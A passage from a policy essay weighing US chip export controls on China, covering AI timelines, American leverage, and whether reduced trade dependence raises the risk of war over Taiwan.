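Controls look better under forecasts that AI able to do most research will arrive in the late 2020s, because the benefits of controls come before the drawbacks. Suppose, for illustration, that controls hold China back until 2031 but make it self-sufficient in 2033 instead of 2037. If the AI arrives in 2028, the United States still has its lead. If it arrives in 2035, that lead is gone, and China no longer needs the American suppliers it would have depended on until 2037 without the controls.

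The American lead is also fragile, because Chinese companies could copy a model through distillation or theft much faster than they could build a chip industry. And it makes AI safer only if the leading companies use some of it to slow down. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends both extending the lead to "buy more time to manage risks" and preparing for international agreements. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. China would have to take part in any such agreement, and it may be less willing if it expects the United States to use the time to get further ahead.

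### Spending leverage

Critics of broad controls worry that the United States will have less leverage after the delay, and Clayton and colleagues argued for restraint because of this danger. The Asia Society also finds a contradiction in American policy. Officials promised a "small yard" of restricted technologies with a high fence around it, but they also restricted advanced computing, which a huge range of industries uses.

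Camba expects American leverage to last because chips keep improving. He considers three outcomes possible. The West keeps its advantage if China remains shut out of advanced chips and loses its power over rare earths, or if China gets by with mid-range chips in a partly separate market. In the third outcome, America's allies stop cooperating and China temporarily recovers.

His argument depends partly on continued sales. He wrote in January 2026 that exports of weaker chips kept Chinese companies dependent on American software and paid for the next generation of American products. Those sales have since stopped, at least for now. Nvidia can fund its research from sales elsewhere, so it will probably stay ahead, but it is losing its influence over Chinese programmers. The result may be closer to Camba's partly separate market than to lasting American dominance.

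### Dependence and the risk of war

Another objection is that trade gives countries more to lose from war, so reducing dependence makes war more likely. The historical evidence is mixed. Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that expectations about future trade matter more than its current level. A country that depends on imports has a reason to keep the peace while it expects them to continue, and a reason to fight if it expects to lose them. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, four months after an American embargo cut off most of its oil.

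A war in Taiwan would probably stop production at TSMC, which makes nearly all advanced American AI processors. Chinese AI companies already have little access to TSMC, so they would lose less than Nvidia's customers. But China assembles much of the world's electronics and needs huge numbers of ordinary chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American one. The AI controls have therefore removed only a small part of what China would lose in a war.

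The truce of October 2025 is more direct evidence that dependence can restrain both countries. Each had threatened measures that would have badly hurt the other, and each backed down within weeks. But both governments have since been trying to become less vulnerable. If China can get enough chips without the United States, or the United States enough rare earths without China, that country will have less reason to back down next time.
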